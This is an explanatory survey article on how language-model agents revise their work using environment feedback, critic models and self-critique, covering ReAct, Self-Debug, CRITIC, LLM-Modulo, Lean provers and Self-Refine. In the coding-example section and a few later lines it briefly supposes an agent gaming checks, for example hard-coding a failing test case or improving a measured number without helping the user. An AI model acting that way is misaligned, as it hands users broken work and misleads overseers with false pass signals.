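# Feedback in language-model agents: how they revise their actions using environment signals, self-critique and critic models

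## What feedback is and where it enters an agent's loop

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act, receive the results and act again. Feedback is any signal about earlier actions that can change later ones. Examples include a failed software test, a score in a game, a comment from a second model and the model's own remark that its draft contains a mistake. Researchers agree that agents need such signals on long tasks, but they disagree about which ones improve the agent's work.

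### Language models, context windows and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single call to the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt, the model's input text, into tokens. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns these back into text. The model picks each new token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

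Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside its network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Any information specific to the current task must therefore fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens in one call, counting both input and output.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is a program that the model can request in writing, such as a shell command that lists files. The model only produces text, so the harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt for the next call. In Codex, this repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user instruction. Unless the harness adds a check, the model's output determines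 when the work counts as finished.

### The loop in symbols

Let x stand for the prompt, with the task and the instructions. At step t the model receives the state s_t, which consists of the prompt and all past actions and observations:

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

The agent samples its next action from a probability distribution π, its policy, which depends on the state:

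a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

The environment returns an observation o_t, and the harness appends both to the state:

s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)

The environment is everything outside the model that its actions affect and that returns results, such as a shell, a website or a test suite. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) also includes the user. An observation is what the environment returns after an action. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with its actions and observations in order. Within one attempt, feedback affects the agent's behaviour only by entering the state, which changes the probabilities for the next action.

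The state s_t records what the agent has received, which can differ from the actual condition of the environment. Gao and colleagues therefore model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard construction in which the agent cannot see the true condition and receives only observations that depend on it. For example, if a program contains a fault that no test exercises, no test result in s_t will reveal it.

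*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early method for combining reasoning with tool use, added written "thoughts" to the actions an agent can take. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it becomes part of the state, so it can influence the next step. Self-critique, a model's assessment of its own output, enters the loop in the same way.

On long tasks, the state often omits some of the record. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, both Codex and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code replace it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Compaction can lose feedback. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models several attempts at each task, with feedback after every failure, and compared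 keeping the earlier attempts in full with replacing them with a summary. Using a summary lowered the success rate by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and by 7.2 points on a set of research tasks, but made little difference on two sets of Python exercises.

### One cycle of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks for a function called median, which should return the middle value of a list of numbers, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. In its first action, a_1, the agent writes a function that sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. The observation o_1 confirms only that the file exists. The agent runs the tests in a_2, and o_2 is an error message showing that the function returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of the expected 2.5. In a_3, the agent writes a thought noting that the code never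 averages the two middle values. It edits the function in a_4 and runs the tests again in a_5, and o_5 shows that they all pass.

The error message o_2 is environment feedback. It came from running the code, and the model could not have changed it by wording its answer differently. The diagnosis in a_3 is self-critique, even though the error message prompted it. The message shows only that one input gave the wrong output, so the model has to infer why. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main weakness of feedback from tools, since the model may blame the wrong cause even when the report is accurate. An agent could also respond to o_2 by adding a special rule for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, which would pass the test and leave the function broken. Yen and colleagues evidently wrote the feedback messages for their coding experiments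 to discourage this. Each message shows up to two failed tests, with the call, the expected output and the actual output, followed by an instruction to fix the general logic and not hard-code the cases.

The agent could also have reread its function before running any test and noticed the missing average. That would be unaided self-correction, in which a model revises its first answer without any outside information about whether it was right. Researchers usually call this "intrinsic self-correction".

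A critic is a model, or a separately prompted copy of one, that judges or advises the agent. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes three roles. One model produces an output, a critic maps the task and output to feedback, and a refiner maps the task, output and feedback to a new output. One model can fill all three roles. In the median example, a critic could review the draft before the first test run or explain the error message after it. It could also act after o_5, when everything passes, and point out that the function still crashes on an empty list, which no test covers. In each case the harness would append the critic's comment to the state as text, alongside the observations.

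### How far feedback reaches

The error message in the example affected the agent's next action but had no effect after that attempt ended. The same message can have longer-lasting effects, depending on what the harness and the developers do with it.

If the attempt fails, the harness can start the task again and put the earlier attempt into the new prompt. Yen and colleagues formalise this case. Before attempt t, the agent has a history H_{t−1} of earlier attempts, each paired with its feedback, and it samples a complete new attempt from π(· | x, H_{t−1}). It stops at the first success or when it runs out of attempts. Some systems add a reflection, a written lesson that the agent draws from one attempt and reads before a later one. In the coding case, it might be a reminder to check lists of even length.

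Feedback from one task can affect later tasks if the agent saves information outside its context window and reloads it. Anthropic describes agents that keep a notes file, and one that played the video game Pokémon for hours and resumed from its notes after each context reset. A survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gives the general rule as S_{k+1} = U(S_k, τ_k, F_k). Here S_k is whatever the system can change about itself after episode k, such as its notes or tool library, τ_k is the trajectory, F_k is the feedback, and U is the procedure that combines these to produce S_{k+1}.

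Feedback has its widest effect when it changes the model's weights. Developers collect successful and failed trajectories and train the model to make the successful kind more likely. The feedback then affects every future task without a note or error message in the prompt. Tayal and colleagues follow one coding agent through these stages and conclude that feedback is better classified by when it takes effect than by its source, because the same words have different effects at different times. For example, an error message redirects one repair when it is in the prompt but alters the policy π when it is in a training set.

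### Pass or fail, a number, or text

Feedback also differs in form. The simplest form is a pass or fail verdict. A number can express degree, such as the share of tests that passed. Text can describe the fault and suggest a fix. Pan and colleagues note that a number is easy to use in training but gives little detail about what to correct, while text is more expressive but harder to turn into a training objective.

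A signal can change form on its way to the agent. In *ALFWorld*, a text game about household tasks, the environment returns a sentence after each command. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) turns these sentences into numbers for training. An action gets −1 if the reply matches a list of negative phrases, such as "Nothing happens". Otherwise, it gets +1 if the reply matches a positive phrase, such as "You pick up", and 0 if it doesn't. The rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it discards most of the sentence, so picking up an object earns +1 whether or not the task calls for that object.

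How much pass-or-fail feedback alone helps seems to depend on the model and the task. Yen and colleagues compared five attempts with this feedback against five independent attempts without any. On the two sets of Python exercises, the feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points, but changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. They suggest this is because Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed once it knows that it did.

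Text feedback is not necessarily better than a verdict. Yen and colleagues studied tasks that require specialist knowledge from the prompt, where graders check each answer against a list of requirements. Pooling five models with 30 tasks each, they measured how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt.

| What the agent received before trying again | Missed requirements repaired |
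|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict of failure | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the list of requirements | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the list | 73.8% |

A critique written without the grading criteria thus did no better than starting over. Feedback helped when it gave the agent information it did not have. The last row should be applied to practice with some caution, because a critic that has the grading list is much like an examiner giving hints, and most real tasks come without such a list.

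### Where feedback comes from

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025), sorts feedback by source into internal, external, multi-agent and human. Internal feedback comes from the agent itself. External feedback comes from other models or from tools such as compilers, search engines and game interfaces. Multi-agent feedback passes between agents that cooperate or debate.

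The categories are clearly defined, but actual systems do not fit neatly into them. Liu, Bai and colleagues classify ReAct under internal feedback. Its thoughts do come from the model, but its observations come from outside. When a ReAct agent answers a factual question, its search action returns the opening sentences of a Wikipedia page, and the model reasons from those. Elsewhere the same survey counts web knowledge as external. Liu, Wei and colleagues have a similar difficulty with a different scheme. They place ReAct among the methods of "reflective" feedback, alongside systems in which a model criticises itself, but list the source of its feedback as "action outcomes". The IJCAI survey puts MetaGPT, a team of software-writing agents, under multi-agent feedback, although its agents revise code using execution records, which would count as external feedback in a single agent.

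These surveys label whole methods, but a method usually combines several signals, so labelling each signal is more informative. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, with four kinds of feedback that an experimenter can switch on separately. With no feedback, the model gets only its own earlier answers. Execution feedback is the result of running the answer, and model feedback is a judgement by a language model, possibly the same one. Correctness feedback is a single bit that records whether the answer is right. It depends on an oracle label, which is the true answer or the knowledge of whether an answer is right. An experimenter can supply this label, but it is usually missing in use. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat correctness feedback as an upper bound on what revision can achieve. A failed test in a real project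 is weaker evidence than an oracle label, because the test may be wrong or incomplete.

People give agents feedback by instructing them, correcting them during a task and choosing between their outputs. Liu, Bai and colleagues note that relying on people alone is often impractical because it demands continuous attention from experts. The discussion below covers automatic signals, which programs and models produce without human involvement.

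### The question that divides the field

Researchers disagree about where feedback must come from for revision to improve an agent's work. Some think it must come from the environment, because a model that could recognise its error unaided would probably not have made it. Others think a model can usefully criticise its own work, since finding a fault in a finished draft may be easier than avoiding it while writing. A third group would use a separate critic whose training, instructions or information differ from the agent's. A fourth holds that the ability to correct must be trained into the agent's weights, whatever feedback it receives afterwards.

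## The view that the environment must supply the correction

A model that gets a fact wrong will often repeat the error when it checks its answer, because it uses the same weights both times. A search result or a program's output doesn't come from those weights, so it can contain information the model lacks. Some researchers conclude that revision reliably improves an agent's work only when the agent receives this kind of external signal.

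Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University defends a strict version of this view. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can propose plans but cannot verify them. They say the common expectation that checking is easier than producing, which holds for many problems in computer science, applies to programs that reason through a problem. If a language model mostly retrieves text that resembles its training data, it may have difficulty checking even a problem that is easy to check in principle. Consistent with this argument, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 did worse when it judged its own answers and better when the judge was a sound verifier, meaning a checker that never accepts a wrong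 answer under the rule it implements.

Those experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and models have become much more capable since. The argument for outside checks still applies to them, because they make fewer mistakes but their self-critique is not guaranteed to catch the ones that remain.

Reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), an introduction to a talk by Sutton from the Canadian institute Amii, describes their thesis as a shift from learning solely from human data to learning from a system's own interactions. Silver and Sutton want rewards to reflect what an action caused, whereas many current systems rely on a person's opinion of the action. They date the new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system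 that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad through "continual interaction with a formal proving system", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. They are mainly concerned with feedback that changes a model's weights, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues describe a loop that can leave the weights unchanged.

### Observations during the task

ReAct shows the basic cycle. To answer a factual question, the model generates a thought, sends a request to Wikipedia and receives the result, repeating these steps until it submits an answer. It can open a page or retrieve the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase.

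Yao and colleagues compared this cycle with a version in which the same model reasoned without Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two pages, ReAct did slightly worse (27.4% correct against 29.4%). On Fever, a set of factual claims to verify, it did better (60.9% against 56.3%). The researchers then read 200 HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of the failures with it. However, 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same steps. These results fit Liu, Bai and colleagues' point that the value of any external feedback depends heavily on the quality and relevance of the information.

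The agent must also interpret its observations. In the household game ALFWorld, ReAct completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt, against 45% for an agent that received the game's replies but wrote no thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes ReAct's results in such games to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. ReAct's scores are therefore weak evidence that the observations themselves corrected the agent.

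Robots provide clearer evidence, because a physical action can fail even when the plan is sensible. In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a language model chose from a library of skills, such as picking up an object. After each skill, a success detector recorded in the prompt whether the skill had worked. In some versions, the prompt also listed the objects in view. The model could then retry the skill or choose another.

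In 120 kitchen trials, a system without this feedback succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding the success detector raised the rate to 48.7%, and adding the object list as well raised it to 60.4%. The feedback mattered most when the researchers deliberately made skills fail. On drawer tasks under these conditions, the system never succeeded without feedback but succeeded 44.4% of the time with a success detector. People supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so these results overstate what an automatic system could do. But in a smaller tabletop test with automatic recognition, the two signals together raised success from 20% to 90%.

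The success detectors were not sound verifiers, so their signals could be wrong even though they were independent of the model's judgement. If a detector missed a success, the robot tried again unnecessarily, and if a detector reported a success that had not happened, the model planned its next step as if the action had worked.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop to improve programs. GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing code that controls a character. When the code runs, the game reports unmet conditions, such as two missing planks, and the code interpreter reports invalid operations. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in the game. In response to the error message, it changed the program to make a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 then reads the character's state, judges whether the task is complete and, if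 not, suggests what to do. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

Voyager supports the view only in part. When Wang and colleagues removed each type of feedback in turn, removing the GPT-4 judge reduced the number of items discovered the most, by 73%. The judge is itself a model, but its verdicts are based on facts that the game reports, such as the contents of the inventory. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that simulators such as Minecraft therefore act as verifiers, even when researchers do not describe them that way. The judge still made mistakes when the facts needed interpretation, and sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

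### Revising a complete answer

An agent can also write a complete answer and then check it with a tool. Chen, Lin and colleagues applied this to code in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023). The model writes a program, and the harness runs it on unit tests, which compare its output with expected values. The model then explains its code line by line. The explanation and test results go into the prompt for the next version. The process stops when the feedback indicates that the program is correct, or after ten rounds.

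Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, extended the method to factual questions and mathematics. Given a task x and an answer y_i, the model calls a tool and produces a critique c_i that includes the result. It then samples a new answer:

y_{i+1} ~ π(· | x, y_i, c_i)

For factual questions, the model writes a Google query and receives up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, it writes a Python program and receives the program's result or error message.

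Both papers also tested revision without the tool, which lets readers separate the value of outside information from that of reviewing the answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best feedback format in each condition for Self-Debug.

| Task and model | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C++ to Python, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
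| Short Python problems, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Multi-page factual questions (HotpotQA), ChatGPT | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k), ChatGPT | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Mathematics with tables (TabMWP), ChatGPT | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Outside information made the largest difference in code translation and factual questions. The translation result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the prompt contained all ten tests for each function, so the model could revise until it passed the same tests used to score it. The short Python problems give a fairer measure because the model saw only one of three tests. Almost half of the improvement on those problems occurred without running any code.

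On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT gained most of its improvement without the interpreter. Gou and colleagues still conclude that outside feedback is crucial for consistent improvement, and their results with an older model, text-davinci-003, support the claim about consistency. On GSM8k, revision without the interpreter lowered that model's score from 70.1% to 68.3%, while revision with it raised the score to 72.2%. Together, these experiments suggest that a tool helps most when the model lacks a particular fact, such as an encyclopedia entry or a program's actual output.

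Newer models still benefit from such signals, but unevenly, as the 2026 experiments by Yen and colleagues on Python exercises showed.

### LLM-Modulo: generate and test

In CRITIC, the model interprets search results and determines whether its answer needs to change. The LLM-Modulo design proposed by Kambhampati and colleagues uses outside programs to determine correctness.

The model reads the problem and proposes a plan, which several critics then examine. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Soft critics assess things like style and user preferences, and may be language models. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, a language model can translate it. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model proposes another plan. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error or a full list of errors,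 and some critics can also suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

Let V_1, …, V_m be the hard critics. The loop returns a plan y only if

V_1(y) = V_2(y) = … = V_m(y) = accept

If no plan passes before the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it returns no solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues report results from Blocks World, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The critic was VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of what each action requires and changes. If a plan calls for picking up a block that has another on top, VAL rejects it and the model receives the reason. Performance rose to 82% within 15 rounds of this feedback, compared with about 35% for GPT-4 in a single attempt. The same method reached 70% in Logistics, a package-moving domain, but only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with disguised names for the actions and objects.

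The researchers acknowledge that conventional planning software can solve some of these puzzles with far less computation. They recommend LLM-Modulo for problems that do not fit one formal language, such as a travel-planning benchmark on which the best prompting methods gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a success rate of 0.7%. Adding critics that check constraints such as the user's budget raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds, which implies a success rate of only around 4%.

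### What soundness guarantees

If the hard critics are all sound, any plan the loop returns satisfies all their rules, however unreliable the model is. Even in the disguised version of Blocks World, every plan VAL accepted was correct according to VAL's description of the puzzle.

Soundness does not guarantee that the loop will find a plan. Suppose that each attempt has probability p of being correct and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct plan in k attempts is

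1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts is correct is 79% when p is 0.1 but only 1.5% when p is 0.001. Real attempts are not independent, because useful feedback should raise p from one round to the next. But if the model never proposes a correct plan, the verifier has no correct plan to accept. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this limit in terms of completeness, which they say depends on the model's ability to generate all the potentially relevant candidates.

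Soundness also does not guarantee that the rule is right. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests among the hard critics, but passing them does not prove that code works on other inputs, such as the empty list that crashed the median function. Similarly, a language model can write VAL's formal description of the domain, with human experts correcting it, and any error the experts miss could lead VAL to accept a plan that fails in practice.

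### Proof search with the Lean checker

Mathematical proof suits this approach best. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs, and its checker verifies every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. The checker returns error messages that the model can use when it rejects a proof. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes existing provers as using this feedback for learning, search and proof repair.

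*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) documents such a system in detail. The model reasons at length and writes a complete proof, which Lean then checks. If the proof fails, the harness adds the error messages to the prompt and the model writes a new version. The main experiments allowed two revisions and measured success as pass@32, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

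Revision raised the larger model's score from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems mostly at high-school level. It also raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 57 on PutnamBench, which has 644 university competition problems. Part of this gain could come from extra tries, since each of the 32 attempts could include three proofs with revision. Without revision, 64 attempts solved 89.8% of the MiniF2F problems and 128 attempts solved 90.5%.

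A longer experiment gives stronger evidence for revision. Lin and colleagues allowed five revisions and a context of 128,000 tokens, and the model solved 92.7% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts. Without revision, it reached 92.2% with 8,192 attempts of up to 30,000 tokens each. Going by these maximum lengths, the revising model used about one-sixtieth as many tokens. When the researchers allowed revision but withheld the specific error messages, performance fell significantly, so the content of the messages was useful beyond showing that the proof had failed.

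This improvement came from both the errors Lean supplied and what the model had learned about responding to them. Half of the inputs in the model's reinforcement learning were first-round corrections, and its ability to correct kept improving as that training went on.

Other recent systems use error messages differently. In *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), the model gets a limited number of attempts to correct a proof. If these fail, the system drafts an outline with gaps and tries to prove each gap as a separate theorem. *Compile to Compress* (2026) focuses on what proofs with the same error message have in common. The messages omit much of the mathematical context, but they often show the structural reason for a failure, such as an unsolved goal. Proofs that look quite different can therefore need similar repairs, and a model can learn a repair that applies to many of them.

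Even Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so Lean can verify a proof of a mistranslated theorem without any sign that something is wrong. People who examined a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier Lean dataset found that over 80% were incorrect translations of the original mathematics. Lin and colleagues trained a better translation model, but 72 of its 300 test translations still failed.

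### Signals available to a coding agent

Few signals in ordinary software work are as strong as the result of a proof check in Lean. A coding agent instead combines several weaker signals, which differ in what they show and when they arrive.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter warning | Suspicious patterns in the source code, such as an unused variable | Whether the program does what the user wants | Once the file exists, before the program runs |
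| Compiler error | Code that breaks the language's rules, usually with its location | Valid code with faulty logic | When the agent compiles the code, before the program runs |
| Failing test | An input that gives the wrong result, often with the expected and actual values | The cause of the fault and any behaviour that no test covers | After the relevant code has run |
| Screenshot | Visible faults, such as overlapping text or a missing button | Hidden data and screens that the agent has not opened | After the program has started and drawn the page |

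A linter is a program that inspects source code without running it. It gives warnings early and takes little compute, but many of the warnings concern style or harmless code, so an agent can spend effort on changes that don't help the user. A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run and rejects code it cannot translate. The errors it reports are usually more serious than a linter's warnings, but it will accept a median function that never averages the two middle values of an even-length list, because the code follows the language's rules.

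Tests can catch faults that don't crash a program. Among the programs that Self-Debug repaired, the original fault was a wrong output in 62% of cases for code translation and 69% for short Python problems. The rest had runtime errors that stopped the program, so an agent that looked only for crashes would have missed most of the faults.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) examines agents that write their own tests. The computer runs the program, but the model chooses the expected output, so the test is not fully independent of the model, and a failure may mean that the test is wrong. The paper also distinguishes feedback about the final result from feedback about intermediate states, such as the value of a variable halfway through the program. The final output can show that there is a fault, and intermediate values can help the agent locate it.

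Of the environment signals, a screenshot requires the most interpretation by the model. It records what the program displayed but not whether that was correct, so a model that can read images must decide whether anything is wrong. Voyager could not use screenshots because, as *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out, its designers built it around a text-only model. When the agent constructed buildings in Minecraft, people had to look at the results and describe spatial errors that it could not see.

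An agent may build on a fault before any signal exposes it, so the timing of feedback matters. One response is to request feedback earlier. *Learning Lean Feedback* describes Generative Compilation, a method that gets real compiler feedback on partial programs while the model is still writing them. Its developers have demonstrated it for Rust. Tests and screenshots are harder to get early because they need something that runs.

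### Tasks without a checker

The obvious objection is that many tasks, such as writing an essay or a business strategy, have no program that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this also weakens the evidence for self-critique. Without a formal measure of an essay's quality, researchers cannot easily show that a model's criticism improved it. They also point out that a program can check some parts of an open-ended task. A good holiday has no formal definition, but a program can add up its cost. In the travel-planning study, language models wrote working code for the hard critics and several common-sense critics. With light human supervision, a model also listed the kinds of critic the task needed.

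LLM-Modulo permits language models as critics for the remaining questions of style and preference, without any guarantee of correctness. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the arrangement to planning for NASA missions, where people and automated systems each confirm that they have no objection from their own perspective. This is reasonable for tasks with many separate constraints, but less convincing when quality depends on how the parts fit together, because a trip can satisfy every rule and still be unpleasant. When language models write the critics, the design also loses some of the independence that motivated it, unless a person checks the code.

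Silver and Sutton propose measuring consequences. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on their proposal, gives the example of a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep improved. The essay agrees that results can reveal errors that imitation cannot resolve, but objects that a reward-centred account neglects how much people learn from one another through language. An agent can learn about a mistake from a written explanation before making it.

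Measured consequences also give slower and less conclusive feedback than a proof checker. A person's sleep, for example, may take weeks to change, and it responds to stress and illness as well as to advice. The measurement doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, but it does not establish whether a particular recommendation was right, and an agent may find ways to improve the number without helping the person.

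## The view that a model can criticise its own work

Self-critique needs no proof checker or test suite, so an agent can apply it to an essay as easily as to a program. One argument for it is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, just as it is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. A model also writes its draft without seeing how it will end, but has the whole text in its prompt when it reviews it. The review adds computation too, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine, an early self-critique method, among the ways to improve answers by using more computation when the model runs. A critique is also text, so it can carry more detail than a score.

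### Is checking easier than producing?

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle whose solutions are easier to check than to find. In the 4-by-4 version, each row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain each number from 1 to 4 exactly once. Finding the solution can take trial and error, but verifying a completed grid only requires checking 12 groups of four cells and comparing the grid with the original clues.

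Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether language models benefit from this difference. They sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model judge every answer, and discarded the ones it marked down. Their measure is the generation-verification gap:

gap(f) = J(f_kept) − J(f)

J(f) is the accuracy of all of model f's answers, and J(f_kept) is the accuracy of the answers the model kept. A gap above zero means the model's judgements contain some information about which of its answers are right. The table gives results in percent for three sizes of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba.

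| Size (billions of weights) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 13.87 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2.09 | −0.07 | 29.09 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 8.82 | 16.99 | 41.45 | 0.28 |

About 26% of the sudoku answers the largest model kept were right, roughly three times the share among all its answers. The smaller models gained nothing, although the rules are just as easy for them to check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that small models' training data probably includes examples of people checking school mathematics but not sudoku. Kambhampati and colleagues predicted this kind of difficulty.

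No model gained as much as one percentage point on trivia. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that hasn't learned a fact doesn't learn it by reading its own answer. The comparison with sudoku is not quite even, since the models reasoned in writing before judging the sudoku grids but gave a quick correct-or-incorrect verdict on the trivia.

More recent evidence suggests that self-criticism could still help with facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could recognise it. The models consistently learned to recognise facts before they could state them. This gap usually disappeared once a model had seen a fact often enough, so an average over many trivia questions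 may miss a gap that exists only for half-learned facts.

A model that misremembers the final score of a basketball game has a fair chance of catching the mistake on a second look. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for scores from around 2013, it was right about half the time, but it accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected an altered one in 88%. It would probably catch fewer than 88% of its own mistakes, because the researchers chose the altered scores, while its own wrong answers are ones it was already likely to produce.

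Rejecting a basketball score doesn't give the agent the right one, so it has to guess again or look up the game. A repeated number in a sudoku row, by contrast, shows roughly where to make a change. In these tests, raising the reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or checking overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

Facts that change are even harder for a model to check. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their open models on new answers to the same questions, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones. Such a model would approve an outdated claim when checking its own work.

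### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) turned self-critique into a general procedure. One model, M, performs every step, with a different prompt for each. In the steps below, x is the task, each p is a prompt with worked examples, and ‖ joins pieces of text.

1. Draft: y_0 = M(p_gen ‖ x)
2. Feedback: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
3. Stopping rule: if stop(fb_t, t) is true, return y_t.
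4. Revision: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t), then go back to step 2.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback indicates that the output is good enough. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments so the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

The worked examples steer the model towards feedback that identifies a specific part of the draft and proposes a change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then criticised the loop as slow, recommended the formula N(N+1)/2, and used it in the next version.

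Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks on three models, with these scores before and after refinement:

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text with the opposite sentiment | Human or GPT-4 judgement | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Human or GPT-4 judgement | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Human or GPT-4 judgement | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
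| Making code readable | Human or GPT-4 judgement | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 required concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Open-ended tasks gained much more than mathematics, but the measures exaggerate the difference. In the conversation task, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons, against 25.4% for its first replies. A reply that is only slightly better can win most comparisons, so this 49-point gain is not equivalent to solving 49% more problems. GPT-4 was also the judge in some of these comparisons, and a model may favour its own work. The required-concepts task is better evidence because its score doesn't depend on taste.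 It also fits the premise well, since noticing a missing word is easier than fitting 30 required words into a sentence.

In mathematics, the model usually failed to notice its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points, so the model could repair some mistakes it had missed. Results on such problems vary with the set-up, though, and ChatGPT improved without a tool in the CRITIC experiments.

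To test whether refinement was better than writing more drafts, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output from ChatGPT with four independent outputs. Human judges preferred the refined one to all four. The content of the feedback also mattered, but more on some tasks than others. When rewriting text to change its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. When making code faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

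The researchers then read 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful attempts at mathematics and code optimisation. Among the failures, the feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%, so better revision alone would have fixed few of these failures. In a third of the successes, the model improved its answer even though the feedback was partly wrong.

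### Reflexion

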